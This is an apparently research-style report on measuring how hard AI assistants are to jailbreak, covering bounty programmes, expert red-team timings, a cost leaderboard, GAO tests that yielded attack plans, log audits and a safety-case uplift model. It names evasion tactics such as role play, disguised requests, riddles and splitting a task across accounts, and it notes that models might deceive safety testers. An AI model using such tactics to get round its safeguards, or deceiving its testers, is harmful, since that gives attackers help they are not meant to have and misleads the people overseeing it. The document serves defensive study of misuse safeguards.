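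The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with these classifiers in place. It invited 405 people, most with some jailbreaking experience, and estimates that 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its rubric score was at least half the average score of answers from a version of the model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

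They sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The result depends partly on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Under FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, eight answers out of ten would be enough, and some of the nine best reports may have reached that at half detail. But Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Participants had asked vaguer, harmless-sounding versions of the questions, or had got very long answers that happened to cover many points of the rubric.

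One report did seem to contain answers to every question. The team traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but in a test of the whole system it would count as a successful jailbreak, because it doesn't matter to an attacker which part failed.

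The hours of effort are an estimate too. Sharma and colleagues divided the activity logs into blocks of equal length and counted a block as working time if a participant sent a query during it. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey, then repeated the calculation on 100,000 random resamples of those participants to see how much the total varied. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team had widened this interval because checks on held-back survey answers showed that resampling alone gave intervals that were much too narrow. Participants may also have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the total too high.

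Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of estimated work. Someone with a stronger motive might have tried harder, and participants had no financial reason to add more once an answer had half the detail. The protected model refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it would also have been a poor product.

An improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic then held a public demonstration in February 2025, in which people tried to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

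### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so these tests distinguish systems only by the effort a jailbreak takes. Its December 2025 report compares how long it took to get answers to biological misuse requests from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new technique.

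Biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the improvement did not extend to all other subjects. Davies says that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. More capable models were not much harder to attack. Using attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the Institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

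These times are for experts, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that its compliance measure doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures jailbreaking effort in dollars. For the leaderboard it published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried each attack on eight requests in each of five subjects, dropped those that failed on more than half, and tested the rest on larger sets. An attack counted as universal for a subject if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in that subject.

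The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published prices of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak are the money spent on each model divided by these counts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and the 63 may include many variants of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one. Their imagined attacker tries one attack at a time, discards it after a quick test if it does badly, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first that passes. The calculation also allows for near-duplicates:

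| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

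By this measure, jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs slightly more than $300 even in its weakest subject. None of the random attacks was universal in biology against any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless states that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject. The full report supports the narrower claim that $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak universal in at least one subject. The biology result is uncertain because FAR.AI's judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in that subject.

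Expertise made a large difference. Of the 500 attacks that the red-teamer chose, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the random attacks, the rates were 6.3% and 1.8%.

The dollar figures cover only the developers' charges for using the models. They leave out the attacker's time and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on the attacker's method. Without the quick test, the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro rise to $1,900–$6,200 in the four subjects where it was jailbroken. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

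The $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, which the team calculated with the rule of three. It depends on the size of the search, so it is the same for every model and subject where the search found nothing, and it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the average cost were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak for less than $1,500, assuming each dollar had the same chance of success. The bound applies only to attacks built from these techniques. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which cost more to run but can work better against the strongest models.

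### Four chatbots, under 12 hours each

In covert tests in spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead tried to get one workable attack plan from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They succeeded with all four, in less than 12 hours each. Two of the chatbots helped plan a bombing and two an attack on the electrical grid. GAO described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, which it released in November 2026.

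In every case the safeguards triggered refusals, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got round them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found that the chatbots had put together existing information in hours rather than weeks or months.

These results can't be used to rank the chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned each chatbot at random to a single scenario and labelled the results only with letters.

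GAO succeeded with Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI failed to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but their tests were different. GAO needed only one plan, whereas FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks. GAO's testers could also respond to refusals, which FAR.AI's attacks could not, and they worked some months earlier, possibly on older models. A chatbot can therefore resist every universal jailbreak in a large test and still give dangerous help to someone who spends a day on one project.

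### Counting the systems that held

The time testers take to find a universal jailbreak is *time-to-event data*, like the time a machine runs before it breaks down. If testers run out of time before finding one, the observation is *censored*, meaning that a jailbreak would have taken longer than they had, but nobody knows how much longer.

Leaving out the systems that testers failed to break makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Suppose testers break three systems after one, four and ten hours and give up on two others after 40 hours each. The three successful attempts took five hours on average. But if testers find jailbreaks at the same constant rate on all five systems, a better estimate is the total of 95 hours divided by the three jailbreaks found, or about 32 hours per jailbreak.

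When testers find no universal jailbreak, the data give only an upper limit on the rate of discovery. If that rate is constant, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to attempts, so 3,000 hours without a discovery put the 95% upper bound at one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a team with 100 hours would have about a 10% chance of success, and 1,000 people working ten hours each would make about ten discoveries. Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that one small team would not succeed quickly, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold against many attackers.

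GAO's times are censored in the opposite direction, because its summary gives only an upper limit of 12 hours for each. If the four chatbots had the same constant rate of successful jailbreaks, the average time could still be as long as about 19 hours, since all four would then be jailbroken within 12 hours 5% of the time.

The factor of 40 between the Institute's two exact times is also only a rough guide, because luck alone can make one search much longer than another. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant rate for each system, a single search of ten minutes and another of seven hours would be compatible with any true ratio of average search times from about 1.1 to 1,600. The testers knew that the second search took longer because they had to invent a technique instead of looking one up, so the direction of the change is more certain than this calculation suggests.

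### Why the rate of discovery changes

A constant rate implies that the first hour of work is as likely to produce a jailbreak as the hundredth. In practice, testers may succeed at once with a known technique, but if that fails, they may need many hours to understand the safeguards before they have any real chance. Suppose a certain jailbreak takes one person at least 100 hours to develop. Three hundred people working separately for 10 hours each would never find it, but 30 people working for 100 hours each might, even though both groups put in 3,000 hours. The bounty's 4,720 hours averaged about 26 per active participant, so its results may be a poor guide to what a specialist could do in several months.

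When testers try the same popular techniques, their total hours overstate how much they have tested, because the second person to fail with a template learns little that the first did not. Testers who share partial successes can progress much faster than they would alone, but bounty participants compete for money, so they have a reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

Automated attackers make hours hard to interpret. A program can try in an afternoon what would take a person months, so a limit based on human effort doesn't apply to it. Computing cost is a better unit, but it falls as models get cheaper. Calendar time doesn't show how much work an attack took. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentions researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release, which could mean one person's evening or the combined work of hundreds of people.

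Safeguards also change. When a developer blocks a technique, attackers have to search for another, though they keep what they have learned. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among the red-teamer's attacks fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose.

### Few testers, and what they know

Most of this evidence comes from a few teams, and sometimes from a single person. The same red-teamer chose all 500 of FAR.AI's expert attacks, so another expert might have found many more jailbreaks or far fewer. The teams also withhold details that would help attackers. The Institute does not name the two systems in its comparison, and FAR.AI gives its unredacted report only to governments, developers and established researchers. This is sensible, but it means few outsiders can repeat the tests.

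Testers may know more than real attackers do. Anthropic's participants had a description of the safeguards and feedback on their answers, and the Institute works with the companies whose systems it attacks. An outsider with the same skill but without this help would probably take longer. Testers may also have less time than attackers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. If ten people work eight hours a day for five days and find nothing, the upper bound on their discovery rate is still one per 133 hours. After 20 days without a discovery, it would be one per 533 hours.

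All these figures describe the first discovery of a jailbreak. People who copy a published jailbreak skip most of the search, as the Institute's expert did with the ten-minute system. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user. A risk estimate that assumed seven hours per attacker would then be far too optimistic.

Developers can limit the damage if they hear of a jailbreak early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A jailbreak that an honest researcher has already found may therefore keep working until the developer discovers it independently.

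## Jailbreaks in logs of real use

A developer's logs, the stored conversations between users and the assistant, may record jailbreaks that nobody reported. Unlike testers, these users weren't asked to attack the assistant, so the logs can show how often users attempt jailbreaks, which a red team can't measure. The logs can also show which techniques users choose and how often they succeed.

### Two million public conversations

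Developers rarely share their logs, so outside researchers mostly use public collections. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six of them:

| Collection | Conversations | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | People who chose to share their ChatGPT conversations |
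| GRT2 | 72,050 | Red-teamers at DEF CON in 2024 |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | Red-teamers at DEF CON in 2023 |

The study classified conversations by automated toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. It did not look for jailbreak techniques. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored as toxic, as an unsuccessful one if only the user did, and as normal otherwise. Creo and colleagues chose this method because they considered users' intentions too hard to measure.

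By this definition, the logs contained 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreak attempts. Attempts appeared in 5.0% of conversations, 33% of attempts succeeded, and 1.6% of all conversations contained a successful jailbreak.

These are rates of toxic conversation, which may differ greatly from rates of jailbreaking. They include obscene jokes told to users who swear at the assistant, but leave out poison recipes given to users who ask politely. The totals also mix the general public with red-teamers, so they don't describe any one group of users.

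Creo and colleagues mainly asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They sampled 103,981 conversations, with up to 10,000 of each type from each collection. They applied 12 measures to the users' messages, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how well the text could be compressed and how predictable it was to a small language model.

They compared the groups using *Cliff's delta*. Across all possible pairs of messages, one from each group, this is the share of pairs in which the first group's message scores higher minus the share in which the second group's does. Zero means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap. Only three of the 36 comparisons gave a value above 0.15 or below −0.15. The largest was 0.20, for the length of successful jailbreaks compared with normal conversations, which means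 that the longer message in a random pair would come from the jailbreak about 60% of the time.

Users' messages in WildChat also changed little over time, while the assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop in toxicity to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that human jailbreaks can only get so complex in practice, perhaps because of the limits of language and thought, and that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders is not endless.

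### Is there a ceiling?

The data support the narrower conclusion that most people who wrote toxic messages to chatbots in 2024 or earlier used ordinary language. A tester who wants to imitate the general public should therefore use few machine-optimised strings of gibberish and many plain stories, role plays and arguments.

The complexity of a text is a poor measure of how hard it was to invent. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may read like a short story, and a copied template gets the same complexity score whether a novice or its inventor sends it. People also have no reason to write anything elaborate while simple prompts work. The UK AI Security Institute's expert had to invent a technique only for the newer of two systems, which seems more consistent with attackers doing more as systems get harder to break than with attackers having reached the limit of their ability.

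Creo and colleagues also base their argument on the shape of the distributions. None of the 36 combinations of measure and conversation type followed a power law, in which extremely complex messages would be rare but not vanishingly rare. But the alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. The result suggests that very complex jailbreaks were rare in this sample, but it doesn't show that people can't write them.

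The most skilled attackers are probably missing from the data. LMSYS and WildChat offered free access to chatbots and published the conversations, so anyone with a valuable jailbreak or a dangerous aim had good reason to go elsewhere. The red-teaming events and ShareGPT were meant to represent more advanced users, but most of the conversations that Creo and colleagues read in a sample from these three collections were not jailbreak attempts.

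They acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks for others to copy, and they warn against publishing such attacks carelessly. This considerably weakens the case for a ceiling, because the limits of ordinary users' ingenuity don't protect the assistant if those users can copy an expert's jailbreak.

### What users try

Before researchers had large public logs, they gathered jailbreaks from places where people shared them. One collection of 666 prompts is named after DAN ("do anything now"), a popular role play. Such collections show which prompts people thought were worth sharing, but they leave out most failures and can't show how many people used each prompt.

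*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took prompts from LMSYS and WildChat instead. The team began with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful answer. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for those tactics and any new ones.

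GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics, an average of 6.3 per prompt, and the team grouped these uses into 5,688 clusters. Some tactics, such as opening with a content warning, blaming the model for not complying or disguising the harm as humour, had not been systematically documented before. These users came up with their tactics without being asked to, unlike the students Giarrusso and colleagues studied, who had been told to attack a model.

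The same procedure found only 510 clusters in the DAN collection, but that collection has just 666 prompts, and a larger collection will nearly always contain more kinds of tactic. DAN had more clusters per prompt, 0.77 against 0.34 for the logged prompts. Comparing it with 666 logged prompts drawn at random would be fairer. The 16,854 logged prompts also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the team kept only those that worked on a weak model.

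The team then had a language model combine users' tactics into new attacks. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, these succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests. PAIR, an established automated attack, succeeded on 78.6%. A program can therefore build strong attacks from ordinary users' ideas, which is another reason to doubt the ceiling.

### Asking the users

Surveys can reach people whose conversations are not public. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in summer 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get something the chatbot had refused, half of them more than once. Only 42% had ever been refused, so about two thirds of those people had tried to get past a refusal.

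Users gave three reasons for their attempts about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting particular information. Many of these attempts would not count as jailbreaks if the term means seeking forbidden help. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another believed the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The 28% is the share of users who said they had ever tried a jailbreak, so it can't be compared with the 5% of conversations that Creo and colleagues counted as attempts. If each of 100 users had 500 conversations and 28 of them tried one jailbreak each, about one conversation in 1,800 would contain an attempt. The survey also didn't ask whether the attempts succeeded.

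### Figures from the developers

Developers have much better data. OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says people also review flagged activity because automated systems may pick up signs of trouble without fully capturing what the user meant.

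The figures that companies publish are much less informative:

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% flagged | Anthropic traffic flagged by classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Production traffic during a trial |
| 11.4 million bans, January to June 2026 | Anthropic accounts banned for any violation | None published |
| Over 200 referrals, July to September 2026 | Cases of possible violence that OpenAI reported to the authorities | None published |

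None of these figures is a count of successful jailbreaks. The first comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved on the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues had tested. They ran the new system on Anthropic's real traffic as a *shadow deployment*, in which classifiers record their verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system.

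The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% reflects a change in the classifiers and doesn't mean that users attempted fewer jailbreaks. A flag rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. In tests of other versions, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat. Once deployed, such a system blocks what it flags, so most of the conversations it flags will be failed attempts or harmless. The successful jailbreaks will be mainly among the conversations it let through.

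Anthropic's bans fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), then rose steeply. The next two editions of *System Trust and Reporting* give 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

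The first two editions mention only violations of the company's usage policy, while the later ones also mention its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. The wider definition may explain part of the rise in 2025, but not the almost eightfold increase in bans in the following six months. More users, more fake accounts or stricter enforcement could all have contributed, but outsiders can't tell without the total number of accounts or a breakdown of bans by reason. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower than either figure.

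OpenAI's referrals are even harder to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no number of users or conversations and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which statistics the reports will include.

Misuse reports describe individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency and used ChatGPT to help defraud young men in Indonesia. A scammer may not need a jailbreak for this, because a friendly message to a stranger looks harmless. A count of misuse cases would therefore include many that involved no jailbreak, and it would miss people who jailbroke the assistant out of curiosity and did nothing with the answer.

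### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a successful jailbreak, and a developer searches its logs with a detector that catches 95% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, the detector will flag 95 of the 100 with successful jailbreaks and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged conversations, or 0.94%, contain a successful jailbreak. If the developer reported the share of conversations flagged as its jailbreak rate, the reported rate would be about 100 times the true rate.

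A detector with a lower false positive rate of 0.05% would help, but it would still raise 500 false flags alongside the 95 correct ones, so 84% of its flags would be wrong.

The formula for correcting a judge's errors helps little here, because misestimating the judge's false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points would shift the estimated jailbreak rate by about the size of the true rate.

### Audits of a weighted sample

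The developer could instead have people read a random sample of conversations, but jailbreaks are too rare for this to be efficient. In a sample of 10,000, reviewers would expect to find one jailbreak, and they would find none 37% of the time.

Reviewers find far more jailbreaks for the same amount of reading if they sample by detector score, reading a large share of the high-scoring conversations and a small share of the rest. They then weight each jailbreak to represent the unread conversations too, so if they read one in five conversations from a group, each jailbreak found there counts as five. This weighting, known as the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, gives the right answer on average however poor the detector is, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection and the reviewers judge correctly.

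The table continues the example of a million conversations, with the flags rounded to 10,000 and divided into two groups:

| Detector score | Conversations | Read | Jailbreaks found | Each counts as | Estimated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| High | 8,000 | 1,600 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 330 | 0 |

Reviewers read 5,600 conversations and estimate 95 jailbreaks. The 95% interval for flagged conversations is about 70 to 120, but the estimate for unflagged conversations is much more uncertain. Reviewers find no jailbreaks in the 3,000 unflagged conversations they read, but by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 990 missed jailbreaks. Finding just one jailbreak in that sample would have added 330 to the estimate.

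Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations to bring that limit below 100. At two minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a large company. They could reduce the hours by also sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed jailbreaks are likely to be more common. A second expert should check every jailbreak found among the unflagged conversations, because one mistaken verdict there would have such a large effect.

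Reviewers should also record failed attempts, which are needed to calculate the share of attempts that succeed. A detector trained to find harmful answers may give refusals a low score, so the developer would need another detector, trained on users' messages, to choose which conversations to sample for failed attempts. If the audit estimated that 2,000 conversations contained an attempt and that 95 of those attempts succeeded, the success rate would be about 5%. The reviewed conversations could also supply realistic prompts for testing the next model, much as Williams and colleagues used past ChatGPT conversations for their forecasts.

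A published audit would need to state the period, the product, the definition of a jailbreak and the number of conversations in each group. It would not have to reveal any conversation or the exact scores that trigger the detector.

### Jailbreaks outside the logs

An audit can still miss some jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the parts of a forbidden request through a harmless-looking text, or had the model answer in riddles and code names. Both the detector and a reviewer who reads quickly may miss these. An attacker can also spread a task over several accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

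Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 49% under one jailbreak that disguises requests and 32.3% under another. Some hidden jailbreaks would therefore be of limited use to the attacker, but the two attacks differed enough to suggest that others could reduce the model's abilities less.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no logs with the developer, so their jailbreaks can't be counted in any company's jailbreak rate.

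Some conversations are also missing from the logs because users delete them or refuse to let the company keep or reuse them. In the survey by Grosse and Ebert, only 14% of regular users knew that they could keep their data out of training. People who had tried to get past a refusal rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly than other users did, so they may be more likely to find this option. Whether opting out of training also removes a conversation from safety reviews depends on the company's policy, which an audit report should explain.

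Finally, users may behave differently when they know they could be watched. A free website that publishes conversations might attract people who want to play with jailbreaks and deter those with something to hide. News of bans and police referrals may discourage some attackers and drive others to different services. If half the people who jailbreak an assistant switched to models on their own computers, the jailbreak rate in the developer's logs would fall by about half, even if they all kept jailbreaking as often as before.

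## From red-team results to an estimate for a deployed assistant

Red teams can measure how hard an assistant is to jailbreak, and developers can see from logs how often people try. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm successful jailbreaks would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to estimate that harm from red-team results. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The paper's example is a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected harm.

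The attacker in this case is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A *misuse attempt* means more than two weeks of work towards the attack itself, so one misuse attempt can include many jailbreak attempts.

### From hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of the attack. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer these requests, and the developer records how many each person has gotten answered after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the assistant's would be without safeguards.

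The developer tests some safeguards separately. Banning red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The patching schedule also needs adjusting for the test. The hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update, whereas a novice could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

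An *uplift model* converts the hours into harm. Experts estimate the number of misuse attempts a year, *a*, the average damage from a successful one, *D*, and the distribution of the time *t* that novices are willing to spend, *f*(*t*). They also estimate *p*(*t*), the probability that a misuse attempt of length *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the *uplift*. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

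The red team's results determine the success curve for the protected assistant. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes an extra time *E*(*r*), so

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, only later. Suppose novices make one request a day and the red team needed an extra day for each answer. Thirty days with the protected assistant are then worth 15 days with the unprotected one. With invented figures for everything else, the calculation might look like this:

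| Length of misuse attempt | Number per year | Success with no assistant | With unprotected assistant | With protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 90 days | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 5 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.76 | 0.215 |

If each success did $1 billion of damage, the unprotected assistant would add $695 million of expected harm a year and the protected one $150 million. The developer could release the protected assistant if the threshold were $200 million, but not if it were $100 million.

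The result depends on how the extra time accumulates. If the red team instead found a universal jailbreak after ten days and patching failed to remove it, a novice with 180 days would lose ten days rather than 90. The seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed would hardly matter to someone planning to work for months. In this model, bans and fast patching can therefore add more delay than a long initial search.

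Setting *T* is hard as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident as severe harm. That defines the size of an incident, but *T* also requires a judgement about what probability of such an incident is acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a numerical threshold measures risk directly but is difficult to apply reliably, because future risks are complex and uncertain. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, sees the companies converging on a different threshold for biology, based on whether a model gives significant help to non-experts.

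### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

1. **Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.** The US Government Accountability Office got a workable attack plan from each of four chatbots in less than 12 hours. A plan is not an attack, but the more of the work an assistant does, the more successes will take less than two weeks and drop out of the calculation. A developer can lower the cut-off. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.
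2. **The number of misuse attempts is fixed and they are spread evenly over the year.** News of a jailbreak or an attack could inspire a wave of them. Expected harm is proportional to *a*, so the developer can use the highest plausible number, if the experts can agree on one.
3. **Misuse attempts are independent.** They aren't if novices copy one another. This matters less than it seems, because the expected total is the same whether or not the successes come in clusters. But a shared jailbreak also raises each copier's chance of success, and the success curve has to allow for that.
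4. **The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes.** The calculation uses the same *a* and *D* with and without the assistant. If the assistant made attacks more destructive or encouraged more people to try, the model would understate the risk. This may be the hardest assumption to make conservative, since the developer would have to guess how much *a* and *D* would grow.
5. **Novices make the same requests in the same order and only lose time.** Real attackers can skip a blocked request, ask for a substitute or take the request to a weaker model, such as the two in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that cost less than $300 to jailbreak. The formula also gives an absurd result if evading the safeguards takes long enough. The calculated chance of success then falls below the chance with no assistant, although the novice could simply stop using it. The developer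 should use whichever of the two chances is higher.
6. **Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.** A limit of three might suit slow laboratory work, but someone writing malicious software could use far more. Clymer and colleagues recommend choosing an upper bound for this number. That is cautious for patching, because a novice then gets more answers before each update. In the uplift formula it has the opposite effect, since a higher *Q* means more requests to get past the safeguards for the same progress. With three requests a day in the example, 30 days with the protected assistant would be worth only 7.5 unprotected days instead of 15, and the estimated risk would fall. A developer would need to choose the cautious value separately for each purpose.

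### Who may stand in for the attacker

The hours are a cautious estimate only if the red-teamers are at least as good at jailbreaking as the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards and add participants from a public bounty for variety. The contractors would get a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply, and the developer would drop those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants would be paid only for requests the assistant fulfills. No contractor should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a release and lower the shares' value.

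Red-teamers also need access to everything a novice could use, including other AI models, black markets and money to buy jailbreaks. They must know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. They may word requests as they like and start with the easiest ones, which a novice working through the steps of a real attack often can't do.

The developer must not train the safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the same patching that will run after release. Otherwise, the measured hours would overstate how well the safeguards protect against other attackers.

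A less obvious choice is how much feedback to give red-teamers. In the main version, they can submit an answer every few minutes and learn its score each time. A real novice doesn't get these scores and may lose weeks following a wrong instruction. Clymer and colleagues consider a heavy penalty for wrong submissions more realistic, but it works only if the red-teamers don't already know the right answers.

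These conditions are stricter than those of most tests described so far, but they require only that red-teamers be more competent *on average* than individual novices. Among thousands of novices, a few may be unusually talented or lucky, and the others can copy their jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the tests after release, when red-teamers can look for jailbreaks online as novices do.

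The estimate also requires the model to behave in the test as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues judged in May 2025 that language models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to show this again for each more capable model.

### Combining different kinds of attacker

The safety case covers only novices and produces a figure for harm. To estimate what share of all jailbreak attempts succeed against a product, a developer has to combine the success rates of different attackers.

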